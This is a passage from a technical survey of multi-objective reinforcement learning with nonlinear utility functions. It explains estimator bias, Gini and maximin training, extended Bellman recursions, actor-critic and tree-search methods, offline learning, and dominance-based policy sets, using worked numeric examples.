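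Agarwal and colleagues train a separate model, called a critic, to predict each objective's future return, so the old predictions are still usable when the weights change. They tested this approach on deep-sea treasure and network scheduling.

### Bias from estimated weights

The agent doesn't know its value vector and has to estimate it from sampled episodes. For an ordinary reward, this adds noise but no bias. *Joint Optimization of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Policy Gradient Based Algorithm* (2021) points out that the standard estimator is biased when the utility is nonlinear.

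Suppose there is one objective with true value J = 1, the utility is ln J, and each episode's return is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The correct weight is 1/J = 1. An agent that estimates J from one episode uses a weight of 2 half the time and 0.67 the other half, which averages 1.33. Averaging two episodes before taking the reciprocal reduces the mean weight to 1.17, and averaging four reduces it to about 1.08. Making more updates doesn't reduce the bias if each update still uses the same number of episodes.

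The bias changes the policy the agent learns when some objectives have noisier estimates than others. If every weight were too large by the same factor, the agent would only take larger steps in the right direction. Suppose the estimate for B's objective is either half or one and a half times the true value, with equal probability, while the estimate for A's is exact. The weight on B's objective is then a third too large on average, and the agent settles on playing A with probability 3/7 instead of 1/2. The Nash-trained agent therefore has an unintended preference for whoever has the noisier returns.

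Ganesh and Aggarwal (2026), in *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how this bias increases the number of samples needed. If the partial derivatives of u have no jumps and change at a bounded rate, the bias from a batch of B episodes is at most proportional to 1/√B. Keeping it below ε then takes about 1/ε² episodes at every update. Earlier policy-gradient methods therefore needed on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples in total to get within ε of the best utility, compared with 1/ε² in ordinary reinforcement learning. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the number of samples by 10,000 in the first case and by 100 in the second.

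Their remedy is a multi-level Monte Carlo estimator, which works as follows:

1. Estimate the weights from a single episode.
2. Draw a level q = 1, 2, 3, … with probability 2^(−q), and use 2^q episodes.
3. Estimate the weights from all of these episodes and again from the first half of them. Multiply the difference by 2^q and add it to the estimate from step 1.

If 2^q is above a chosen cap, the agent skips the correction and uses just one episode. Multiplying by 2^q cancels the probability of drawing that level, so the average correction is the sum of the differences at all levels up to the cap. The intermediate terms in that sum cancel, leaving the estimate from the largest batch minus the single-episode estimate. Adding the correction to the single-episode estimate therefore gives, on average, the estimate from the largest batch. With a cap of 10,000, the agent uses about 13 episodes on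 average but has the bias of a batch of 8,192. However, individual estimates are much noisier, since a rare level can produce a very large correction.

Ganesh and Aggarwal prove that this method needs on the order of ε⁻² samples, up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that an ordinary natural policy gradient, which adjusts each step for how strongly the parameters affect the policy, achieves the same sample rate without the multi-level estimator if the second derivatives of u change at a bounded rate. Overestimates and underestimates of the value vector then nearly cancel, so the bias shrinks like 1/B, roughly as in the logarithm example, where each doubling of the batch halved the bias.

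Nash welfare meets both smoothness conditions as long as nobody's value gets close to zero. Maximin and the Gini function meet neither, because their weights jump when two people swap ranks. The multi-level estimator is mainly useful for utilities that meet only one of the conditions, such as a squared penalty for falling below a target.

The theorems also assume that the policy class can approximate the optimal policy and that moving the parameters in any direction changes the policy noticeably. Ganesh and Aggarwal give the softmax as an example of a class with no approximation error. A softmax gives each action a score and converts the scores to probabilities. But adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a softmax with one free score per action violates the second assumption. The main text contains no experiments, and a useful one would measure how much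 the bias matters at the batch sizes engineers already use.

### Training for Gini welfare

Siddique and colleagues adapted three standard algorithms to the Gini function. Two of them, A2C and PPO, are policy-gradient methods. The adapted versions estimate everyone's value from the starting states, sort the people from worst to best, and apply the Gini weights in that order in the next update.

The adapted version of the third algorithm, DQN, learns a vector of Q-values and picks the action with the highest Gini score. However, it scores each sampled next state separately, so it maximises the expected Gini score instead of the Gini score of expected returns. By Jensen's inequality, the expected score is only a lower bound on the intended objective. The algorithm also learns a deterministic policy, although the fairest policy may have to randomise.

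The experiments tested the algorithms on three problems: conserving sea otters and the abalone they eat, controlling traffic lights for four roads, and dividing bandwidth among sixteen computers in a data centre. Each Gini weight was half the one before it. The results are averages over 50 training runs for the otters and traffic lights, and over 20 for the data centre, where DQN was left out.

In all three problems, each adapted algorithm got a higher Gini score than its original version and distributed returns more evenly. The original versions did better on the plain average, as expected. The adapted DQN did well on the otters but less well on the traffic lights, where the adapted PPO had the best Gini score. Training on the Gini function therefore changed behaviour in the intended direction, but the comparisons don't show how close the agents came to the optimum, because all the baselines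 were trained on averages or followed simple fixed or random rules.

The bias from estimated values also affects Gini training, mostly when two people are nearly tied. With actions A and B and a weight of 0.9 on the worse outcome, the best policy plays A a quarter of the time, which makes the outcomes equal. Near that point, noise in the estimates often puts the two people in the wrong order. The gradient then averages to zero only where the estimates rank the first person as worse off about 19% of the time, so the agent ends up playing A somewhat too often. More accurate value estimates bring the frequency of A closer to a quarter.

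### Training for the worst-off objective

*The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Byeon et al., 2024) turns the maximin problem into a search for weights. Any weighted average of the objectives is at least as large as the smallest one, so the best achievable weighted average is never below the best maximin score. Linear programming duality implies that the lowest of these best averages, over all choices of weights, equals the best maximin score.

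With weight w on the first objective, the best score in the two-action example is the larger of 3w and 1 − w. This is lowest at w = 1/4, where it equals the maximin value of 0.75. But both actions score 0.75 at those weights, so an ordinary value-based agent may play only one of them, which leaves one objective at zero.

Park and colleagues solve this by adding a small reward for randomness, α times the entropy of the policy. The agent then plays each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), so the policy changes gradually as the weights change. With α = 0.1, the best weight in the example becomes about 0.22, and the agent plays A exactly a quarter of the time. In other problems, this reward can leave the agent slightly more random than maximin requires.

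The algorithm alternates between learning Q-values for the current weights and updating the weights. To decide how to change the weights, it makes several copies of the Q-network and trains each for one step with slightly different weights. It then uses linear regression to estimate the slope of the copies' values with respect to the weights. In the traffic experiment, about 20 copies were enough.

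One test used a maze with one item of type 1 near one exit and three items of type 2 near another. Another used a traffic junction with more cars arriving from the north and south, where the returns are negative waiting times. Park and colleagues averaged results over five random seeds.

| Training objective | Maze: type 1 items (of 1) | Maze: type 2 items (of 3) | Traffic: return of the worst direction |
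|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum of expected returns (Park and colleagues) | 0.96 | 2.88 | −1,455 |
| Average of the objectives | 0.76 | 2.56 | −2,397 |
| Expected minimum | 0.64 | 0.60 | −1,837 |

The maze is poor evidence about fairness because the agent can collect everything. Park and colleagues note that it has a single Pareto-optimal point, so an agent that maximised the average perfectly would also reach that point. The baselines lost because they learned badly, not because they were maximising the wrong preference.

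The objectives in the traffic test conflict. The algorithm learned weights of 0.43 for the north, 0.30 for the south, 0.15 for the east and 0.12 for the west, and the standard deviation across directions fell to 174.8, compared with 937.2 for the average-trained agent. When Park and colleagues kept the weights equal and left the rest of the algorithm unchanged, the gap between busy and quiet roads widened again, which is good evidence that learning the weights caused the improvement. It is less clear whether the method beats other ways of optimising maximin under SER, because neither baseline had that objective. The expected minimum is an ESR objective, and a gradient method with nearly all the Gini weight on the worst direction would have been a closer comparison.

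### When the utility is not concave

The chain rule applies to any differentiable u, but without concavity the agent may get stuck at a local optimum. Suppose the utility is V₁² + V₂² and the agent again chooses between A and B. Its utility is 9p² + (1 − p)², which falls until p = 0.1 and rises afterwards. An agent that starts at p = 0.05 will learn to play only B, for a utility of 1, although playing only A would give 9. Knowing the transition probabilities doesn't help, because the known-model problem has the same two local optima. The regret and sample-complexity guarantees also no longer apply.

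When u is convex, as here, some deterministic stationary policy is optimal, but there may be millions of those to compare. A utility that jumps at a threshold is harder for gradient methods, because its slope is zero on both sides of the jump and the agent gets no signal to move towards it. Such a utility may also have no optimum. Siddique and colleagues state that their existence result holds for any monotonic function, but the earlier counterexample with a bonus for x > 0 shows that it does not.

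Some non-concave utilities can be made concave by a strictly increasing transform, which leaves the best policy under SER unchanged. For example, the product (V₁ + 1)(V₂ + 1) isn't concave, but its logarithm is. A designer should therefore look for such a transform before settling for a local optimum.

A threshold is often easy to rewrite too. The requirement V₁ ≥ 4 on the first objective is linear in d, so the program stays convex if the designer adds it as a constraint instead of adding a bonus to u for meeting it. Capping an objective's contribution to the utility at the threshold also keeps the utility concave, but ignoring the objective below the threshold does not.

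## Training an agent on the utility of each episode

Under ESR, the utility of one episode is an unbiased sample of the policy's score, so training avoids the bias that estimated weights cause under SER. The difficulty is in choosing each action, because its value depends on the rewards the agent has already collected.

### Why the Bellman equation fails

Standard algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state as the best achievable average of the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

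V(s) = maxₐ E[r + γV(s′)]

The equation leaves out past rewards. This is harmless with a scalar reward, because the reward collected so far adds the same amount to every option. But when u is nonlinear, the utility of the total is not the utility of past rewards plus the utility of future rewards, so past rewards can change which option is best.

In one example, an episode has two steps. The first step gives a reward of (2, 0) or (0, 2) with equal probability, whatever the agent does. In the second step, the agent chooses between (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). Rewards are not discounted, and u(x, y) = xy.

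| Second action | Utility after (2, 0) | Utility after (0, 2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| (0, 2) | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Whichever objective is missing | 4 | 4 | 4 |

An agent that looks only at future rewards picks (1, 1), because its product is 1 and the others' products are 0. Its average score is 3, the most that any policy without memory can achieve here, since randomising only averages the scores in the first three rows. An agent that remembers the first reward scores 4 every time. In a similar example with n people, Fan and colleagues show that a stationary policy can get as little as 1/n of the attainable Nash welfare.

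The best action can also depend on earlier returns when there is only one objective. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Hayes, Reymond and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of investment bankers with a guaranteed salary and a bonus that depends on their returns. After a loss, only increasingly risky trades can still earn the bonus, so a banker who is behind should act differently from one who is ahead.

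The best action also depends on how many steps are left. Suppose an agent has collected (4, 1). It can collect another (1, 0) per step where it is, or take two steps to reach a place where it would collect (0, 1) per step. With one step left it should stay, for a product of 5. With three steps left it should move, because moving leads to (4, 2), with a product of 8, while staying leads to (7, 1), with a product of 7.

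### The extended recursion

Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, prove that the agent needs to know only the current state, the accrued reward and the number of steps left. Let c be the accrued reward, t the number of steps left and T the length of the episode. The best attainable expected utility is then

V(s, c, 0) = u(c)

V(s, c, t) = maxₐ Σ P(s′|s, a) · V(s′, c + γ^(T−t) r(s, a), t − 1), summed over s′

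The utility function appears only in the first line, which applies when the episode is over and c is the full return vector. In the example, the value after (2, 0) is 4, the largest of u(4, 0) = 0, u(2, 2) = 4 and u(3, 1) = 3. The values after (0, 2) and at the start are also 4.

The second line assumes that the state and action determine the reward. If rewards are random, as in the first step of the example, the designer has to average over them inside the recursion instead of replacing them with their mean. The mean of the first reward is (1, 1). A planner that used this mean would calculate that receiving (1, 1) in the second step gives a total of (2, 2), with a utility of 4. It would choose that action, even though the action's utility actually averages 3.

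The drawback is the size of the table. If totals run from 0 to 20 in steps of 0.1, each objective has 201 possible totals. Three objectives then have 201³, or about 8.1 million, possible accrued vectors for every state and time step. With 100 states and 20 time steps, the table has about 16 billion entries, and a fourth objective would make it 201 times larger. A table indexed by whole histories would be far larger still, since 100 states allow 10⁴⁰ sequences of 20 states.

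Once the state includes c and t, a designer can also use a standard algorithm with a scalar reward. The simplest reward is u(G) at the end of the episode and zero before then. Kim and colleagues instead reward each step with the change in utility, u(c + r) − u(c). These changes add up to u(G), apart from a constant, and give the agent feedback before the episode ends. With either reward, the designer should apply any discounting when computing c, and the algorithm should not discount the scalar reward. If the changes in utility are 0 and then 4, an algorithm that discounts them by 0.9 per step counts 3.6 instead of 4, and the agent learns a preference for early utility that the user didn't specify.

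### Hardness when there are many objectives

Fan and colleagues prove that finding the policy with the highest expected Nash welfare is APX-hard, even in an environment without randomness. This means that for some constant factor, no efficient algorithm can always get within that factor of the optimum, unless P = NP.

The proof starts from the problem of dividing indivisible items among people who value them differently. Each item becomes a state, and the agent visits the states in a fixed order, choosing who gets each item. That person's component of the reward is what the item is worth to them, and the other components are zero. At the end of the episode, the return vector lists the total value of each person's items. A policy with nearly the best Nash welfare therefore gives a nearly best division, and earlier work had shown that approximating the best division to within some constant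 factor is NP-hard.

The problem is hard because the benefit of giving someone an item depends on everything else that person gets. The agent doesn't need memory to act optimally, since it visits each state once, in a known order, and some stationary policy is therefore optimal.

Fan and colleagues nonetheless offer a practical method, welfare Q-learning. For each state s and action a, it stores a vector Q(s, a) that estimates the future reward on each objective. After k steps with accrued reward c, the agent takes the action with the highest welfare W(c + γᵏQ(s, a)). However, the algorithm updates Q as if the agent will next take the action whose Q-vector alone has the highest welfare, regardless of c. This keeps the table of Q-vectors small but makes some estimates wrong.

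The method solves the two-step example because no decision follows the second action. Now suppose an agent with (2, 0) can either take a guaranteed (0, 1.8) and stop, or move on to a choice between (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). The algorithm stores (1, 1) as the value of moving on, so it calculates a product of 3.6 for stopping and 3 for moving on. It stops, although moving on and then taking (0, 2) would give 4. The stored vectors are also averages, so the algorithm treats an even chance of (10, 0) or (0, 10) later in the episode as a guaranteed (5, 5).

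Fan and colleagues claim that the Q-vectors always converge, though not necessarily to an optimum. Their proof relies on a false lemma, that each update brings any two Q-tables closer together. Suppose the two actions in the next state have vectors (10, 1) and (1, 10.1), with products 10 and 10.1. Changing the first vector to (10.2, 1) alters the table by only 0.2, but it gives the first action the higher product, so the vector that the update passes back jumps from (1, 10.1) to (10.2, 1). Barring ties, the method still converges in environments where no state can recur within an episode, because the estimates settle from the last step backwards.

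In experiments with 50 runs, welfare Q-learning had the highest Nash welfare of the methods tested on two grid worlds. In one, a taxi serves passengers at several origins, one at a time. Switching between policies that each served one origin came close, but only after a search for the best switching interval, which was 227 steps. In the other grid world, an agent gathers gold, gems and swords. When Fan and colleagues raised the reward for a sword to 50, an agent trained on a weighted sum began to gather swords and ignore gems, while an agent trained on Nash welfare gathered about the same mix as before. Learning slowed as the number of objectives grew.

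### An approximation for few objectives

Peng, Tian and Fain make the extended recursion practical by rounding. After each step, their algorithm, Reward-Aware Value Iteration (RAVI), rounds every component of the accrued reward down to a multiple of α. It then fills in the table from the last step to the first.

The guarantee needs a smooth utility. For every error ε there must be a distance δ such that changing the totals by less than δ, summed over objectives, changes the utility by less than ε. Rounding loses less than α per objective per step, so an episode with d objectives loses less than dTα. Setting α = δ/(Td) keeps this below δ. Peng, Tian and Fain prove that the resulting policy is within ε of the optimum, and that the running time is on the order of

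|S|² · |A| · (dT²/δ)^d

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions.

A bonus for reaching a threshold fails the smoothness condition because the utility jumps at the threshold. The geometric mean meets the condition if the totals are bounded, but it is so steep near zero that δ has to be about ε²/T with two objectives. The paper's own example, the sum of ln(xᵢ + 1), is less steep and uses δ = ε/d. Even then, two objectives, 100 steps and ε = 0.1 require α = 0.00025, or about 160 billion accrued vectors per state and time step.

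The number of objectives is in the exponent of RAVI's running time, so this result is consistent with the hardness proof. For two or three objectives, the running time is polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and steps. In the proof by Fan and colleagues, every person is an objective and the number of people grows with the problem, so RAVI's running time grows exponentially on those problems. If only two people share items with small whole-number values, there are few possible pairs of totals, so the recursion finds the best division quickly.

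Peng, Tian and Fain tested RAVI on a taxi grid with two to five queues of passengers, and on a scavenger task where an agent collects resources and avoids enemies. They used α = 1, far coarser than the guarantee requires. But a coarse grid can be exact. If each delivery counts as 1 and nothing is discounted, all totals are whole numbers, rounding loses nothing, and the utility doesn't need to be smooth. These are some of the scores, averaged over ten runs:

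| Task and utility | RAVI | Welfare Q-learning | Best other baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, two queues, Nash welfare | 7.56 | 5.34 | 6.41 |
| Taxi, two queues, minimum | 3.00 | 0.39 | 4.07 |
| Taxi, five queues, Nash welfare | 2.31 | 1.18 | 0.00 |
| Taxi, five queues, minimum | 1.70 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Scavenger, resources minus a penalty for heavy damage | 3.40 | 1.44 | 1.20 |

RAVI outperformed the baselines in most comparisons, but with two queues it achieved a lower minimum than a baseline that alternates between single-queue policies. When RAVI maximised the power mean with p = −10 on the same task, it scored 5.279 in every run, which is the power mean of 5 and 6 deliveries. That policy has a minimum of 5, so an exact planner that maximises the minimum should have reached at least 5, but RAVI reached 3. Rounding can't explain the gap, so the cause is probably in the implementation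 or in some difference between the runs.

The entries for a given time step don't depend on each other, so a graphics processor can compute them in parallel, which made the experiments about 560 times faster. A companion algorithm learns the transition probabilities while acting, but its stopping rule requires the best attainable utility as an input. The experiments don't include this algorithm, and they use only environments without randomness. Still, a designer with a known model, two or three objectives and whole-number rewards should probably try the recursion before any learning algorithm, if only to find out what score is possible.

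### Policy gradients and critics

Larger problems need neural networks, which can take the accrued reward as an extra input and generalise between similar totals. The basic method is expected utility policy gradient (EUPG), which Diederik Roijers and colleagues introduced in 2018. The agent plays a whole episode, computes u(G), and changes its policy π in the direction

u(G) · Σ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ, cₜ, t), summed over the steps of the episode

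Each action in the episode becomes more likely in proportion to the final utility. An ordinary policy gradient gives an action credit only for the rewards that follow it. EUPG can't separate those rewards from the earlier ones, because u applies to the sum of all the episode's rewards. A poor action in a lucky episode therefore gets as much credit as the good ones, which makes learning slow and noisy.

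The usual benchmark is Fishwood. At each step the agent is either at a river, where it catches a fish with probability 0.25, or in the woods, where it finds a piece of wood with probability 0.65. A meal takes one fish and two pieces of wood, and the utility is the number of complete meals. An agent with two pieces of wood, no fish and five steps left should fish, which gives it a 76% chance of a meal.

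No policy can average more than about 1.54 meals in an episode of 13 steps. An agent reaches this average by completing each meal before starting the next, which wastes no attempts as long as the agent sees each result before choosing where to go.

MOCAC, which Mathieu Reymond and colleagues published in 2023, adds a critic that predicts the distribution of future return vectors. The critic assigns a probability to each point on a grid of possible returns. To compute expected utility, the algorithm adds the reward accrued so far to each point, applies u, and averages the results, weighted by probability. It then credits an action with the change in expected utility from one step to the next, so good and bad actions in the same episode can get different credit. But the designer has to choose the range of the grid in advance, and the number of points grows exponentially with the number of objectives.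 With eleven values per objective, the grid has 121 points for two objectives and 161,051 for five.

Peng, Pauwels and Baier (2025) avoid the grid in *Multi-Objective Utility Actor Critic with Utility Critic for Nonlinear Utility Function*. The critic in their method, MOUAC, predicts a single number, the expected final utility given the current state and accrued reward. MOUAC credits an action with the average of the critic's predictions at all later steps of the episode, minus its prediction at the current step. Peng, Pauwels and Baier prove that this estimate is unbiased if the critic is exact, because every later prediction then equals, on average, the expected utility of taking that action. While the critic is still learning, its errors carry over to the policy.

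On Fishwood, MOUAC averaged about 1.4 meals, more than EUPG. MOCAC averaged about 1.3 when rerun for comparison, but the original MOCAC paper reports 1.4, so MOUAC's advantage over MOCAC on this task may come from tuning, though MOUAC has fewer settings to tune.

The clearer gain was on LadderWorld, where an agent moves along two rails. Each rail gives rewards for a different objective, crossing between them carries a small penalty, and moves sometimes fail. The utility is the smaller of the two totals, with one of them weighted in some tests. MOUAC learned best, while MOCAC started well but then stopped improving and finished below EUPG. A variant that credited actions with u(G) minus the critic's prediction did almost as well as MOUAC, so most of the improvement over EUPG seems to come from subtracting a prediction rather than from averaging later predictions. This comparison used five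 runs per method, and all of these tests had two objectives, so it is too early to say how well the method scales.

### Tree search

A planner with a simulator can avoid learning a policy. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible futures from the current state, runs a random simulation from each new node to the end of the episode, and uses the results to decide which branches to explore further. NLU-MCTS, a version by Hayes and colleagues, adds the accrued reward to the simulated future reward and scores every node on the path by the utility of that total. Each node corresponds to one history, so the search doesn't need a grid of accrued reward vectors.

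A second version, DMCTS, explores differently, by keeping many rough estimates of each action's expected utility. It adds each new result to about half of that action's estimates, chosen by coin flips. To pick a branch, it draws one estimate per action at random and follows the action with the highest, so it still sometimes chooses actions whose values are uncertain. In a test problem with 20 states, performance stopped improving beyond about 100 estimates per action, while running time kept growing in proportion to the number of estimates.

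DMCTS outperformed NLU-MCTS on a single-objective problem, with both risk-seeking and risk-averse utilities. It also outperformed EUPG on Fishwood. Hayes and colleagues gave the competing algorithms the same number of simulated episodes before each action, which made the comparison fairer than training them once in advance would have.

The main drawback is that the agent needs an accurate simulator while acting and must search again before every step. Random simulations also undervalue positions that require a good follow-up. In the two-step example, a random second action after (2, 0) averages 2.33, although the agent can get 4. More search corrects this, but can take a great many simulations in long episodes.

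### Learning from logged data

Sometimes an agent can't practise, and the designer has only records of past episodes. Kim and colleagues first add the accrued reward and the time to every step in the records. For an ESR user, they then replace the reward vector with the change in utility and run implicit Q-learning, a standard algorithm for logged data. They call this ESR-IQL.

AETDICE, the paper's main method, also handles SER and objectives of the form G(E[F(R)]), which combine the two criteria. It solves the same kind of convex program as for SER, but over visits to the extended states. Since the transition probabilities are unknown, AETDICE estimates a ratio for each recorded step, which compares how often the best policy would take that step with how often it appears in the data. The agent then imitates the recorded actions in proportion to these ratios. A penalty keeps it from straying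 too far from the data.

Estimated averages caused bias in the gradient methods for SER. AETDICE learns the weights on the averages as separate variables, so it never applies G to a noisy average. However, its training loss applies another nonlinear function to a single recorded next state instead of the average over next states that the theory requires. This reintroduces some bias in random environments. The taxi and walking-robot tests would hardly reveal it because their dynamics have little or no randomness.

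The scores on the taxi task with two groups of passengers show how much a user can lose by training for the wrong criterion. Each score is an average of three runs, on a logarithmic scale.

| AETDICE trained for | ESR score | SER score |
|---|---|---|
| ESR | 1.197 | 1.130 |
| SER | 0.110 | 1.804 |

For a user who cares only about ESR, it is unclear whether AETDICE is worth the added complexity. In a maze with three goals, ESR-IQL had a higher ESR score than AETDICE (7.20 against 6.79), but with two goals AETDICE scored slightly higher (6.67 against 6.56). On a simulated running robot whose utility rewards movement relative to energy use, AETDICE scored about 46 and ESR-IQL about 22.

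Neither method reliably beats simple baselines when the data are poor. In one test, agents learned to control a walking robot from mediocre recorded episodes, and the utility was convex. An agent trained on a weighted sum with all the weight on saving energy scored 8,120, while the corresponding ESR-IQL agent scored 6,711. This test favoured the baseline, because a convex utility rewards specialising in one objective, which a weighted sum can express.

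The strength of the penalty also needs tuning. In the maze, Kim and colleagues tried nine values between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁰, which are far smaller than is usual for such methods. The records came from policies with many different priorities, so the agent has to depart far from the recorded behavior to serve any one utility. Comparing penalty values normally requires running the resulting policies, which a designer limited to logged data may not be able to do.

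The records must also cover combinations of states, actions and accrued rewards, which becomes harder with each added objective. If every recorded episode of the two-step example began with (2, 0), the data could include all three second actions and still contain no example of an action taken after (0, 2).

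## Preparing a set of policies when the utility function is only partly known

Training for SER or ESR requires a utility function u, and designers often have only part of one. A committee may have agreed on a power mean but not on its exponent p, or a user may have said only that more of each objective is better. The designer can then prepare several policies and let the user choose later. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (Hayes and colleagues) gives the example of a municipality that relies on solar farms and must choose between building a gas plant and adding battery storage. It wants low emissions and a supply that always meets demand, and it will build only once. Even if it hasn't decided how to trade off emissions against reliability, analysts can work out which options are worth considering.

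A set of policies is sufficient if it contains a best policy for every utility function the user might have. For three actions worth (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), with randomisation allowed, the smallest sufficient sets are as follows.

| What the designer knows about u | Criterion | Smallest sufficient set |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, unknown weights | SER or ESR | First and second actions |
| Strictly increasing | SER | Every mixture of the first and second actions |
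| Strictly increasing | ESR | All three actions |
| Power mean, unknown p up to 1 | SER | Fair coin between the first and second actions |
| Power mean, unknown p up to 1 | ESR | Third action and either of the others |

Under SER, knowing that u is a power mean reduces an infinite set to a single policy, the coin flip, because its average of (5, 5) is equal across objectives and no policy has a higher total. Under ESR, the third action is best for p below about 0.76, as with the power transforms earlier, and either extreme is best above that. The ESR sets again need no mixtures.

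### Comparing whole distributions of returns

In larger problems, an algorithm has to find such a set by discarding policies that are worse than others for every possible user. Under ESR, this requires each policy's return distribution, which the designer can also use to calculate expected utilities once u is known.

With one objective, policy X first-order stochastically dominates policy Y if, for every level v, X is no more likely than Y to return v or less. Everyone who wants more then gets at least as much expected utility from X. The usual extension to several objectives defines

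F(v) = the probability that the return is at most v on every objective

and says that X dominates Y if F is no higher for X than for Y at every vector v. By this definition, two policies with identical distributions dominate each other. Hayes and colleagues therefore define ESR dominance, which also requires F to be strictly lower for X at some v. They call the set of policies that survive this comparison the ESR set, and their learning algorithm found it in two test problems where each episode is a single choice.

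*Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* uses a slightly stricter condition. X distributionally dominates Y if F is no higher for X than for Y at every v and X has a strictly better distribution on at least one objective taken alone. The distributional undominated set contains the policies that no other policy distributionally dominates.

This set always contains the Pareto front. If X distributionally dominates Y, X's distribution is at least as good as Y's on each objective and strictly better on at least one, so the same is true of X's averages. X therefore Pareto-dominates Y, and Y is not on the front.

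The undominated set can be much larger than the Pareto front, because a single unlikely outcome is enough to prevent dominance. Suppose X returns (100, 100) in 99% of episodes and (0, 0) in the rest, while Y always returns (1, 1). X averages (99, 99), so only X is on the front. Y stays in the undominated set because, unlike X, it never returns (0, 0). An extremely cautious user would choose Y.

The set can also contain unnecessary policies. In the three-action example, F at each of the three reward vectors is the probability of taking the corresponding action. Lowering one of these probabilities raises another, so no policy dominates any other. The undominated set therefore contains every mixture of the three actions, although the three actions alone are enough under ESR.

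Because the set may grow too large to show to a user, the paper proposes a smaller one that also leaves out any policy dominated by a mixture of others. Suppose action C returns (9, 0) or (0, 9) with equal probability, while one alternative always returns (10, 0) and another always returns (0, 10). Neither alternative dominates C, but an equal mixture of them does. The mixture's expected utility is the average of the two alternatives' utilities, so every user who wants more of both objectives prefers at least one alternative to C.

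To check dominance, the algorithm approximates each return distribution on a grid and compares F at the grid points. With 100 levels per objective, comparing two policies takes up to 10,000 checks for two objectives and a million for three.

### Users whom the guarantee leaves out

Hayes and colleagues state their results for every user with an increasing utility function. But their proof for return vectors, like the corresponding proof in *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making*, assumes that the cross-derivative ∂²u/∂x∂y is never positive, so having more of one objective never makes a gain in the other more valuable.

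Sums of concave transforms satisfy this condition, because their cross-derivative is zero. The utility (x + 1)(y + 1) violates it, and so does every power mean of two outcomes with p below 1, since these functions reward having some of both. The patient who multiplies efficacy by comfort, whom *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* uses to motivate its approach, is also outside the guarantee. In that example the patient's preferred treatment happens to survive, but the best policy for such a user can disappear:

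| Policy | Equally likely returns | Average | Expected (x + 1)(y + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (11, 0) or (0, 10) | (5.5, 5) | 11.5 |
| B | (10, 10) or (0, 0) | (5, 5) | 61 |

A distributionally dominates B, so the algorithm would discard B, even though this user would much rather have it.

Hayes and colleagues also define ESR dominance using the probability of exceeding v, and treat this version as interchangeable with the one based on F. The two versions agree when there is only one objective, because the probabilities of exceeding v and of not exceeding it add up to 1. They can differ when there are two, because a return may exceed v on one objective and fall short on the other. Here, B has a 50% chance of exceeding (5, 5) and A has no chance, so A does not dominate B under this version.

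*Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem with a different definition of dominance. Policy X dominates policy Y only if X has at least as much expected utility under every non-decreasing u and their return distributions differ. Equivalently, the two policies' episodes can be paired so that X's return is at least as high as Y's on every objective in every pair, and the distributions differ. Neither of A's returns is at least as high as (10, 10) on every objective, so A does not dominate B, and B stays in the set.

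Cai and colleagues prove that the undominated policies under their definition include the whole Pareto front and every policy that is best under ESR for some strictly increasing u. Their definition is therefore safer for a user who may want balance within each episode. However, the set is at least as large as the distributional undominated set, so the designer still needs a way to reduce it.

### Smaller sets when the objectives are people

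When the objectives are different people's outcomes, the designer can often assume more about u. Any welfare function that satisfies anonymity, monotonicity and the transfer principle ranks an outcome above those it Lorenz-dominates, which have lower running totals from the worst-off person upwards. Under SER, the designer then needs to keep only the Lorenz-optimal set, which contains the policies whose value vectors no other policy Lorenz-dominates. This set is part of the Pareto front, because Pareto dominance implies Lorenz dominance.

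How much Lorenz dominance shrinks the set of policies depends on how much the total falls as outcomes become more equal. Along the edge between (10, 0) and (0, 10), the total is always 10, so (5, 5) Lorenz-dominates every other point and one policy is enough. Along the edge between (9, 1) and (4, 4), the total falls from 10 to 8 as the outcomes become more equal. No point on that edge Lorenz-dominates another, so the set is still infinite if the agent can mix the two policies. The approach also assumes that everyone has an equal claim, so it could discard the best policy for a hospital that gives priority to one group of patients.

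Assuming a power mean with p up to 1 allows a much smaller set, provided that the user accepts a score close to the best. In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim and colleagues define an α-approximate portfolio as a set that contains, for every such p, a policy scoring at least α times the best available score. Suppose the only options are (9, 1) and (4, 4), without mixing:

| p | Score of (9, 1) | Score of (4, 4) | Share of the best score from (4, 4) |
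|---|---|---|---|
| Towards minus infinity | 1 | 4 | 100% |
| 0 | 3 | 4 | 100% |
| 1/2 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 3/4 | 4.52 | 4 | 89% |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 80% |

For every p, therefore, keeping only (4, 4) secures at least 80% of the best score, keeping only (9, 1) secures at least 25%, and keeping both secures 100%. If mixing is allowed under SER, the two unmixed policies secure only about 94%, because at p = 1/2 a mixture averaging (6.67, 2.4) scores 4.27. A user who can mix the stored policies can again secure 100%, but must also choose the mixing probability.

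The percentage applies to the welfare score, not to what each person receives. If a committee keeps only (4, 4) and later decides on p = 1, it loses a fifth of the attainable welfare, but the first person loses more than half, getting 4 instead of 9.

### How the portfolio algorithm works

For N people, the algorithm of Kim and colleagues works as follows:

1. Start at p = −ln N / ln(1/α) and find the best policy for that p. It is also within a factor α of the best for every lower p.
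2. Search for a higher p up to which this policy is certain to stay within α of the best.
3. Find the best policy for the new p, add it to the portfolio and return to step 2. Stop when the search reaches p = 1.

The search relies on the fact that a policy's power mean never falls as p rises. If a policy's score at a low p is at least α times the best score at a higher p, then its score is also at least α times the best at every p in between.

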